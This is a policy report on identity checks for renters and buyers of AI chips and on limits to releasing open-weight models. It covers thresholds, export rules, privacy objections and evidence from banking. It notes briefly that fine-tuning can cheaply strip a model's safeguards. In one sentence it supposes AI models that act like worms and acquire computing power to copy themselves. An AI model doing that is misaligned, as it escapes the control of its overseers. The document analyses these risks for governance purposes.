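# Identity checks for users of AI chips and limits on open-weight models: the arguments and the policy evidence

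## What the two proposals would control

Know-your-customer checks on AI chips and limits on open-weight models are two proposals for keeping powerful AI away from people and governments likely to do serious harm with it. Supporters are concerned about foreign militaries, criminal hackers and would-be makers of biological weapons. The checks would require companies that sell or rent high-end AI chips to verify who their customers are. The limits would set conditions for publishing a capable model for anyone to download or, in the strictest version, prohibit it. Much of the rule-writing has taken place in the United States, home to leading chip designers and most of the large cloud companies.

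The two proposals apply at different stages of an AI model's life, so this section follows one model from the start.

### From chips to a working model

A company that wants to build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, needs AI chips, perhaps thousands of them. These are processors, usually GPUs, that specialize in the arithmetic such models consist of. The company can buy the chips and build a data center, or it can rent them over the internet from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Identity checks would apply at the purchase or the rental.

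The next step is training, in which the chips process a huge body of text and the model predicts each word from the words before it. After every batch, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the next predictions slightly better. When training ends, the weights fit on a portable drive, and anyone who has the files can run the model. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can post them online, which release limits would restrict.

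After that, people use the model by running it ("inference"). Users with the weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a small set of new examples to change how it behaves.

All of this takes compute, or computing power, which has two measures that are easy to mix up. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run is measured by the total FLOP it uses, and a chip's speed by the FLOP it can perform per second.

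Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip from 2024, is a useful example because several US rules depend on it. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the US think tank IFP, gives its speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so US export controls use a score that accounts for length. This score, total processing performance (TPP), is the speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. The H200's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which is also the figure the South China Morning Post gives.

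TPP does not account for memory. According to IFP, arithmetic speed usually limits training, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory. The H200 has the same TPP as its predecessor, the H100, but Nvidia reports that its better memory lets it run language models up to twice as fast. A limit on TPP alone would treat the two chips as equals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) therefore sets a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as a TPP ceiling of 21,000. Under this rule, issued in January, the Commerce Department began to consider H200 sales to China case by case.

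By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text, and running the model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for every token it processes. Suppose the imaginary company's model has 100 billion weights and trains on 10 trillion tokens.

| Task | Compute (FLOP) | Time on one H200 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁴ | 96 years |
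| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 8.4 hours |
| Writing a 1,000-token answer | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1 seconds |

Real chips fall well short of peak speed, an actual answer would take some seconds because of the memory bottleneck, and fine-tuning a model this large would normally take several chips working together. The ratios between the stages matter more than the exact times. Fine-tuning in this example takes a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training run. Training would take a thousand H200s 35 days at peak speed, and assembling that many chips requires a deliberate effort, which is why proposals for identity checks concentrate on this stage. Each answer takes little compute, but after some 30 billion answers of that length, running the model would have used as much compute as training it.

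### Where the idea of customer checks comes from

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking, where they are meant to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. In the United States they are based mainly on the Bank Secrecy Act and the Patriot Act. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) uses the banking rules as the starting point for its proposal, and four parts of the banking practice carry over.

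A bank has to identify its customer and verify the information the customer provides. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to identify its beneficial owners, the people who own or control it, because the account may be in the name of a shell company. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent of a company or has substantial control over it. The bank then checks those names against sanctions lists, such as the Treasury's list of people and firms with whom Americans may not do business. It also monitors the account and, if the activity looks wrong, files a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports and enforces the rules.

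Egan and Heim's version for computing power follows this closely. A cloud provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and beneficial owners, and a general description of how the customer plans to use the chips, including whether it plans to sublet them. It would check the names against the sanctions list and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. It would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile, such as those with unclear funding or those who request far more compute than today's best models took to train. The provider could do this without reading the customer's data, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours convert directly into FLOP.

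Identity checks could also apply to people who use AI models. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes between cloud providers checking the developers who rent from them and AI companies checking the people who use their models. Only the cloud providers' checks are part of the chip proposal. Checks on users require a company between the user and the model, and there may be none when the model has been downloaded.

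### Open-weight and closed models

People can use a closed model only through its developer's servers or a partner's, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the phrase because developers often publish the weights but withhold the training data and the full code. The weights, which are what matter for misuse, let outsiders change the model freely but not rebuild it from scratch.

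A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer recall the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. Had the weights been public, Anthropic could not have stopped copies from running on other people's machines.

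A developer that releases a model's weights also can't monitor how people use it on their own computers. If the developer hosts the model itself, it can look for a customer who keeps asking how to break into a power station's network and close that customer's account.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose the ability to update every copy. When someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix the fault on its servers for all users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and someone with bad intentions has good reason not to. Özcan and colleagues point out that users can also remove safeguards themselves by fine-tuning, at little cost, and cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training without noticing.

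Many users like open-weight models because the supplier loses control of the weights once they are downloaded. A business that builds on downloaded weights need not fear that the supplier will withdraw the model, read the business's queries or suddenly change how the model behaves.

### The forms each proposal takes

Both labels cover a wide range of policies, and an argument against one version often misses another.

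The narrowest version of the chip proposal would have cloud companies verify the identity of only their foreign customers. Egan and Heim would instead check any customer, American or foreign, who uses more than a set amount of compute. They suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of 2023. By one estimate, GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so the burden would have fallen on a handful of well-funded developers, though they expected that number to grow.

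Other versions apply to the chips themselves. Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, the buyer in China must run "rigorous" KYC on remote users, and the exporter must give the US government a list of those from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A government can also count the chips each buyer accumulates. As written in early 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters ship a single buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year without a license, or about 1,700 H200s. The broadest version would register all large chip purchases, at home and abroad, so that officials know who holds hardware capable of a big training run. Egan and Heim do not go that far, but they leave room for a scheme covering hardware sellers and the data centers that technology companies run for themselves.

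The mildest limit on release is voluntary testing, in which a developer lets government experts examine a model before launch. The US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review with a 30-day window. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Mandatory testing would legally require developers to have their models tested, and perhaps to fix any problems found. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press supports this approach. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but would require their developers, like all others, to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

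Staged release goes further. A developer might first offer a model through its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if nothing alarming has been found. Özcan and colleagues favor a tiered system in which a model's degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and on evidence that its safeguards work. The strictest limit would be a ban on publishing models above some level of capability. Indirect measures, aimed particularly at Chinese models, could have a similar effect. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting these models, and talk of sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations signed an open letter against sanctions in July 2026.

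Export licensing is harder to place on this scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) controlled the transfer abroad of secret weights from certain advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights. If a government did require a license for open weights, developers would have to know who was downloading them. An article in Just Security argues that this would destroy "the core of open access". In practice, such a requirement would come close to a ban.

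### Why the two are debated together

Identity checks on compute can detect large training runs, but people who download a published model don't need to do one. In the example above, building the imaginary company's model would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it would be hard to hide buying or renting that much compute from a chip seller or cloud provider. Removing the safeguards from downloaded weights would take a hundred thousand times less compute, or a few chips for about a day. Any threshold low enough to catch that would also catch ordinary businesses. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss models that need little compute, some of which already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons in 2023, and they would leave those models to other safeguards.

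Limits on open-weight models also depend on identity checks for chip users, because restricting the publication of weights does little against an organization that can rent enough chips to train an equivalent model. Each policy covers a route that the other leaves open. Supporters of one therefore have some reason to want both, while critics of either can ask whether the route it leaves open makes it pointless.

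That last argument can be taken too far, because downloading a model does not supply the chips to run it. Someone who wanted to run thousands of copies around the clock would still need a large amount of compute from a seller or cloud provider, who could ask questions. How much this matters depends on the type of misuse. Producing a single set of instructions for a pathogen takes almost no compute, but a sustained hacking campaign might take a lot.

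Both debates also depend on the distinction between selling and hosting. Egan and Heim note that an exported chip cannot be recalled, whereas a provider can cut off rented computing power at any moment and can see how much each customer uses. Published models differ from closed ones in the same way.

By December 2026 the United States had tightened its rules on chips but left the release of model weights largely unregulated. From November 19, exporters needed a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if they knew it would provide more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), about 758 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The same rule removed the 2025 control on the weights of closed models. Federal testing of new models was voluntary and reportedly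 exempted open-weight models from US companies (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, August 2026).

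## The case for identity checks on chip buyers and renters

Supporters of identity checks point to a gap in US export controls. The controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief on a bill before Congress, they did not clearly cover renting the same computing power. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services although it could not have bought them directly. The arrangement became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. A visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security cites the case in Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026), and adds that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers' identities or report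 them to the government.

Beyond the arguments about China, supporters expect the checks to reveal dangerous training runs by anyone, including Americans, and to help investigators trace crimes.

### Why compute makes a good checkpoint

A government that wants to know who is building powerful AI could watch the training data, the algorithms, the finished models or the chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its argument on the fact that chips are physical objects, while the other three are files that people can copy in minutes. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips to someone, and officials can count them. A big training run is also hard to hide because a large data center draws so much power. In addition, a few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

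Two months after proposing the customer-check scheme, Heim and Egan submitted *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023) to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy at least 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days, if the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed. At $5 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $350 million. By their count, fewer than a dozen organizations trained models on that scale.

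A cloud company would notice a customer renting 48,000 chips. In 2023, customers who wanted more than 512 usually had to negotiate with the provider, which often designed large clusters around a particular customer's needs. Billing records also provide most of the measurements a regulator would want. An invoice for 48,000 chips over 60 days would show about 69 million chip-hours. The provider could use that figure to calculate the maximum FLOP the customer could have performed, but not whether the customer had used it for one training run or fifty.

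Few companies can supply clusters this large, so a regulator would deal with far fewer firms than a bank regulator does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to airlines, which already verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to some people on the government's behalf.

This argument assumes that compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Egan and Heim say more computation "typically" means greater capability, but accept that better algorithms weaken the link. Their scheme therefore depends heavily on where the government sets the compute threshold and how often it revises it.

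### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

A customer enters the scheme by crossing a compute threshold. Egan and Heim first based the threshold on models like GPT-4, but in their December submission they raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. The imaginary company described earlier used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its model, about a seventeenth of the new threshold, so it would not face the full check.

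Most customers on this scale order their chips in advance, so the provider could check their identity before the work began. The provider would keep a running total for customers who buy time in small amounts, with warnings at perhaps 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. It would cut off access if a customer reached the threshold without having passed the check.

A running total of compute is a crude measure, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. Egan and Heim put total use at up to four times what the final run takes. A developer could therefore cross a 10²⁶ threshold while building a model whose final run uses only a quarter of that. This error would do little harm, since it would only mean some extra paperwork for a company already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute.

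The provider would next verify the customer's identity. Besides the corporate documents, it would collect the date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number of each beneficial owner and key employee, and check what it could against government registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expect this to be easy for honest companies, which have already given their banks the same information.

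Finding out what the customer is doing is harder. A customer can lie about its purpose, and cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' data. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes looking technically impossible. Heim and Egan propose that the provider monitor patterns in network traffic instead. During training, thousands of chips exchange updates in regular bursts, and little traffic leaves the cluster. A company that serves a model to the public sends a steady flow of data to many internet addresses, with dips when its users are asleep. If a customer claimed to be running a chatbot but its traffic looked like training, the provider would have grounds to ask questions.

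The government would define a high-risk profile, and providers would have to report customers who fit it. Matches with the sanctions list or the Entity List are easy to establish. Other signs require judgment, such as a director who works with a research institute in a "country of concern" or large data transfers to and from such a country. Providers would keep records on the remaining customers above the threshold, including anyone they had turned away, in case investigators needed them.

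A new unit in the Commerce Department would receive the reports. It could investigate a customer and direct the provider to pause or end the service. If it found that the computing power was supporting a foreign military or intelligence agency, BIS could impose export controls on that service. Egan and Heim also want Commerce to bar providers from supplying above-threshold compute to firms on the Entity List without a license, so a provider that found a match would have to refuse the customer as well as report it. Providers that deliberately ignored the rules would face substantial fines, and employees who exposed them might receive a reward.

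Customers could avoid the check by splitting a project among several providers and staying below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare their lists of large customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names they have in common without revealing the others. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. They also propose that the Commerce Department collect figures every six months on how much compute each region is renting. A sudden rise in medium-sized orders from China could mean that developers are splitting up their work.

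The government would review the threshold regularly with industry. It might need to come down if better algorithms let developers build the same model with less compute, and it could go up if society became better at coping with AI's risks. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, a rate at which the largest runs would grow 8- to 64-fold in three years. A threshold set in 2023 so that only the next generation of models would reach it would be far below the largest runs by the end of 2026. Raising it would keep the number of customers it covers small, but might miss a dangerous model trained at the old level. Egan and Heim leave that choice to the reviewers, without a formula.

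### Why renting is easier to control than selling

Heim and Egan's submission compares what a government can control when a company exports a chip with what it can control when a company rents one out.

| Object of control | Exported chip | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Controllable at the first sale, but not at resale | Controllable, if the provider checks its users properly |
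| Customer | First buyer only | Controllable through continuing identity checks |
| Use | No control after the sale | Partial: the provider can see how much compute the customer uses |
| Later changes | None | The provider can reduce or stop access at any time |

Heim and Egan call export controls on chips "blunt by necessity". A few advanced chips would make little strategic difference to a Chinese company, but someone could combine chips from many small shipments into a cluster large enough for military work, and the United States might never know. They say their assessment could change if manufacturers built chips that enforced limits on their own use, which researchers were still working on.

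Two qualifications reduce the advantage of renting. A customer who is cut off keeps any model they have already trained, so cutting off access is most useful when the provider does it early. The advantage also depends on the US government being able to instruct the provider. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes a $1.2 billion deal in which the Chinese company Tencent obtained access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips from a Japanese cloud provider. The US government's control over a foreign data center comes mainly from the conditions it can attach when the chips are exported, so its control over rentals there depends on its control over the earlier sale.

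Supporters also disagree about how to use this finer control. Heim and Egan cited it as a reason not to shut Chinese customers out. They wanted to refuse above-threshold compute only to firms on the Entity List, monitor everyone else and tighten the rules quickly if a serious danger appeared. They expected American companies to build the next generation of models first, so the US government would learn of the risks before China could reproduce the models. They also thought a blanket ban would cost American cloud companies business and encourage China to build its own chips.

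Others want to exclude Chinese customers altogether. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a press release welcoming the November remote-access rule, that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". People who share this view would see little sense in refusing to sell China a chip and then renting it the same one. Both policies need identity checks, since a provider must know who its customers are to monitor or exclude the Chinese ones. But evidence that providers can closely monitor renters supports Heim and Egan's policy more than it supports a ban.

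### From cloud customers to data centers and chip buyers

Microsoft's May 2023 white paper, *Governing AI*, proposed that the government license both the developers of the most capable models and the data centers that run them. A developer would have to "know the cloud", meaning that it could use only a licensed data center, its own or someone else's. For sensitive uses, the data center's operator would also have to know the customers using the model. That duty is closer to a check on an AI company's users than to a check on people renting chips. The part most like Egan and Heim's scheme is a suggestion that operators report any use of compute large enough to point to a big training run, so that a regulator could investigate.

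Microsoft's support carries some weight because the company would bear part of the cost. But it would also be well placed to meet the licensing conditions, which smaller rivals might find harder. Egan and Heim welcomed the company's goodwill but warned that the government would need outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its regulator. Microsoft proposed starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on what models can do.

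A cloud provider's customer list and invoices would not reveal a company that buys chips and trains models in its own building. The president would probably have to grant new legal authority before Egan and Heim's scheme could cover chip sellers or companies like this. A chip register would address the same problem through manufacturers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that every maker of high-performance AI chips report its production volumes, technical specifications and sales to an international body. Officials could use the register to see who was making advanced chips, how many, and where they were going, which would help them enforce export controls or an international pause in AI development. The register would not restrict trade by itself.

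A register could show that one buyer had bought 10,000 chips in twenty separate orders, even if no single seller knew about all of them. It would be much less useful if it recorded only the manufacturer's first sale, because chips can change hands several times. Each new owner would have to report too, and inspectors would need to confirm occasionally that the chips were at their registered locations.

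### Three aims that need different checks

Enforcing export controls, detecting dangerous training and tracing crime each require checking different customers and setting a different threshold, though supporters often present them as benefits of a single policy.

For export controls, the main question is who ultimately owns the customer. The provider has to trace shell companies to any parent in China or another restricted country, and may have to do this even for fairly small orders. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a data center in Indonesia. Even if each Blackwell did the work of two and a half H100s, INF Tech would need about 500 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold designed to catch the world's largest training runs would miss it for more than a year. Tan suggests strict checks on known Entity List firms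 and their affiliates regardless of size, and audits of other renters above some amount of compute. BIS (2026) says that the purpose of the November 2026 rule is to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

A rule meant to detect dangerous training needs a high threshold but no exemption for Americans, because the size and type of the work matter more than the customer's nationality. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a company in Texas trains it. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record and verify domestic customers who use compute at the frontier, and would not exempt a technology company's training because the company calls it "internal". Egan and Heim also mention AI models that might behave like computer worms and acquire computing power to copy themselves. Requiring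 every large customer to be a real legal entity would make that harder.

Investigators tracing a crime need records of customers whose use may have looked ordinary at the time. After a cyberattack, they might want to know who rented a certain machine on a certain night. Heim and colleagues list such tracing among the main purposes of record keeping, and providers could often hold the information until someone produced a warrant. A hacker may need only a few chips, or none, so the checks would have to reach small accounts. President Trump's 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity took this approach by covering cloud infrastructure in general. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule would have applied the same approach to foreign customers. Egan and Heim suggest a light check on every cloud account and the full investigation only above the compute threshold.

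### The reply to the charge of overreach

Supporters of identity checks say a high threshold would exempt almost every customer. This is their reply to critics who worry that the checks would burden ordinary businesses and let the government look into private computing. Heim and Egan contrast their scheme with banking, where the rules affect every customer and every transaction over $10,000. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would apply only to companies that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, and the cost of checking a few names and documents is trivial for them.

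On privacy, the CNAS fellow argues that the government would learn who a customer is without seeing what the customer stores in the cloud. The fellow notes that banks already report suspicious activity and that few people regard this as surveillance of everyone's finances. Heim and colleagues add that the records would mostly concern companies, which have weaker claims to privacy than individuals under laws such as Europe's data protection regulation.

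This reply is convincing for a scheme that looks only for the largest training runs, provided the government keeps raising the threshold as the industry grows. It is less convincing for export controls. Providers would have to check many medium-sized customers to find a company like INF Tech, though they could still ignore anyone who was not renting advanced AI chips. The reply hardly applies when the aim is to trace crime, because investigators can use the records only if providers have also identified the small customers whom a high threshold is meant to exempt.

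## The case against identity checks on computing power

Much of the case against identity checks comes from comments that cloud companies, trade associations and civil-liberties groups filed in the spring of 2024 on a proposed Commerce Department rule. The department received nearly 500 comments (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). The rule would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report those whose work could produce a large AI model useful for cyberattacks (Simpson Thacher, *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements*, 2024).

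The duty to check identities applied regardless of how much computing power a customer used, because it came from President Trump's 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity. Much of the opponents' case is therefore about a far broader scheme than Egan and Heim's, and some of it is no longer persuasive if the checks cover only large customers.

### Checking everyone to find a few

The proposal covered any service that gives customers computing resources on which they can "deploy and run software that is not predefined". The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies, data centers and domain registries, argued that a cautious provider would apply this to blog platforms and folders of family photos. This fear had some basis, since the Motion Picture Association, which wanted a broad definition, had already read the proposal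 as covering online advertising services and payment processors.

The cost of the rule depended heavily on this definition. Commerce's low estimate was that 25 providers would have to comply, while the coalition pointed to a census category with more than 17,000 firms. Commerce also expected each provider to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, at about $39 each. The yearly cost of the checks could therefore range from under $100,000, for 25 providers with 100 new accounts each, to $663 million, for 17,000 providers with 1,000 each. Neither figure includes the cost of setting up the system.

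Limiting the duty to foreign customers did not help much, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking everyone. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) points out that if providers took customers at their word, a foreign hacker would simply claim to be American. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group, listed a US passport, a green card and possibly a birth certificate as documents that could settle the question, but not a driver's license, since foreign visitors can get one. The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC) asked government agencies and companies how they distinguish foreign users from domestic ones, and its *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) reports that none had a consistent method.

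CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include major cloud companies, thought this made the rule unlawful as well as burdensome. The Commerce Department based the rule on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions that involve a foreign interest. CCIA argued that the act does not cover an American company renting a server to an American customer, yet the rule would in practice have forced the company to collect that customer's documents.

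If providers apply a compute threshold first, they have to establish nationality only for customers above it, which solves most of the practical problem. A student in Ohio who rents one GPU for an afternoon never has to produce a passport. Egan and Heim's full check doesn't depend on nationality. But it would deliberately regulate Americans too, so if CCIA is right about the law, Congress would probably have to authorize it. Their scheme also includes a light check on every cloud account, and the objection about ordinary customers still applies to that part.

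Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, suggested limiting the checks to customers from "countries of concern" and adjusting the duties to the provider's size and risk. This would reduce the number of full checks, but a customer in China could avoid one by claiming to be in Canada or the US. Providers would still need some evidence of location from everyone, unless a size threshold had already excluded most accounts.

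The International Center for Law & Economics thinks some burden on American customers is acceptable. It argues that cloud providers earn money from anonymous accounts but may not bear the cost of the crimes people commit with them, so providers left to themselves may check too little. It suggests that the government consider wider verification of business customers. The argument about incentives is a good reason to have some checks on small accounts, but it does not show that the checks in the 2024 proposal would have prevented enough crime to justify their cost.

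### What a provider can see

The reporting duty covered models whose capabilities "could be used to aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity". Commerce's examples included generating disinformation and tricking people into revealing information, so the Center for Democracy & Technology concluded that almost any model able to produce text or images would qualify. Commerce intended to publish technical conditions later, but until then a provider would have had to guess which customers to report.

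Providers also said they lacked the information for the reports, which would have had to describe the model, the training run and the customer's cybersecurity practices. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, told Commerce that a provider normally sees only how much computing capacity a customer uses and on what type of infrastructure. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said its members could not monitor what customers ran and probably had no staff who could judge an AI model. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected providers to rely on customers for much of this information, including accounts of the customers' own safety testing and past security breaches. A customer could omit anything it wanted to hide, and the provider would be unlikely to notice without inspecting the customer's private code and data.

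This objection is strong against a rule that depends on what a model can do, but weak against Egan and Heim's threshold, which only requires providers to see the amount of compute. SIIA concedes that they can. It also asked Commerce to define reportable models by technical criteria visible to the provider and to leave out fine-tuning, so the two sides are closer here than the tone of the comments suggests.

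Even with a threshold, officials would learn only that someone is training a large model, not whether it is dangerous. ITIF argues that crossing a threshold is not evidence of bad intent, and that malicious customers can stay just under it.

Under Heim and Egan's proposal, providers would check customers' claims against patterns in their network traffic. Providers would learn more without opening any files, but customers would lose some privacy. Traffic patterns can show how busy a company's service is and when the company is training a new model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI, so a start-up renting from one of them might reasonably not want a competitor to have that information. A rule could forbid the provider's compliance staff from sharing it with the people who build its models, but the customer would have to trust that they obeyed.

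### What happens to the identity records

Under the 2024 proposal, a provider would have recorded each foreign customer's name, address, telephone number, payment details and internet addresses, with the date and time of every access. It would have kept these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. The Center for Democracy & Technology expected many providers to keep copies of Americans' identity documents too, to show auditors they had checked them. The center warned that collections like this would attract the hackers the rule was meant to stop.

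A leak could endanger some customers, such as journalists and dissidents, according to the center. One expert told NSTAC that people under authoritarian governments might avoid American services for fear that their security agencies would obtain the records. The Global Network Initiative expects governments to order providers to hand over such data once it exists (*GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*, 2024). CCIA says other governments could copy the rule and use it against their critics.

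The American government's own access to customer records raised a legal problem. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, apart from narrow exceptions such as emergencies and customer consent. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, point out that the act's description of these companies closely matches the proposal's definition of a cloud provider. The act therefore appeared to prohibit the reports the rule would have required, and Commerce's notice did not mention the conflict. Litt had been general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Salgado had been a federal prosecutor and then Google's director of law enforcement and information security, so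 they are unlikely to object to government access on principle.

Foreign governments also had reasons to worry. Allison and Triolo compare the proposal to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps American courts obtain data held overseas and caused a political backlash in France. They cite a group of French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance".

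Some of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The Center for Democracy & Technology proposed that providers destroy Americans' identity documents promptly after verifying them, and keep less data on foreigners for less time. It also said that the record-keeping duty, unlike the reporting duty, did not conflict with the Stored Communications Act. Microsoft, which had proposed its own "know the cloud" duty a year earlier, asked Commerce to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements", according to Friedman (2024), *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

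These remedies would make the checks less useful for some of their purposes. Detectives investigating an attack from the previous year would want the records that the center wants providers to delete. Officials who need a subpoena to see a customer's name must already suspect something, but Egan and Heim want automatic reports partly to reveal projects nobody suspected. Congress could create an exception for very large training runs, and a narrow one would reduce privacy only modestly. If it covered only a few dozen companies, Egan and Heim's scheme might collect the personal details of several hundred people instead of millions.

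### What identity checks have achieved in banking

Opponents point to the cost of bank KYC, which supporters present as a model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a 2022 survey of global banks by the software company Fenergo, in which a single KYC review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days, whereas Commerce had assumed 20 minutes. SIIA says American banks spent $25 billion on KYC in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue, and calculates that the same share of US cloud infrastructure revenue would be $2.5 billion a year.

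Both comparisons probably overstate the burden for an ordinary cloud customer. Fenergo sells compliance software to banks, and a review that takes at least a month presumably concerns a corporate client, not someone opening a checking account. SIIA assumes that a cloud company would need to spend as much on compliance per dollar of revenue as a bank does, although it stresses in the same filing that cloud computing lacks the legal framework that banks have for identity checks.

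For large customers, the fee would hardly matter even at the bank rate. INF Tech's 2,300 or so Blackwell chips in Indonesia would have generated about $100 million a year in rent at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed for the older H100. A $4,500 review would cost less than 0.005% of that. Delay could be a bigger problem, because an honest developer that had to wait 210 days for its chips might fall a generation behind its competitors.

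It is harder to establish how much crime bank checks prevent. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol compared the money that authorities recover with estimates of what criminals earn. He put recoveries at about $3 billion a year out of roughly $3 trillion, or 0.1 percent. Compliance cost banks and other businesses about $300 billion, a hundred times the amount recovered. In 2011, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized or froze around 0.2 percent of laundered criminal money.

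Other specialists distrust such ratios. Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday (2018) argue in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* that nobody has a credible estimate of how much money criminals launder worldwide, so the total in Pol's calculation could be far off. The amount recovered also doesn't reflect crimes that people abandoned because they could not safely bank the proceeds, or convictions that relied on bank records. These gaps are serious, but filling them might not justify the policy. Defenders of the banking rules cannot measure deterrence either, and it would have to be very large to justify costs on the scale Pol describes.

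### The shell-company experiment

There is better evidence on the narrower question of whether businesses carry out identity checks when the rules require them. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2012). Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 company-formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for a company's real owners to be identifiable, so in practice somebody has to ask for proof of identity. The researchers randomly varied what the emails revealed about the customer. Some emails appeared to come from low-risk countries, while others suggested a link to corruption or terrorism.

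Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms were no more likely to follow the rules when the email mentioned them, and they were less likely to ask for documents when it offered extra money.

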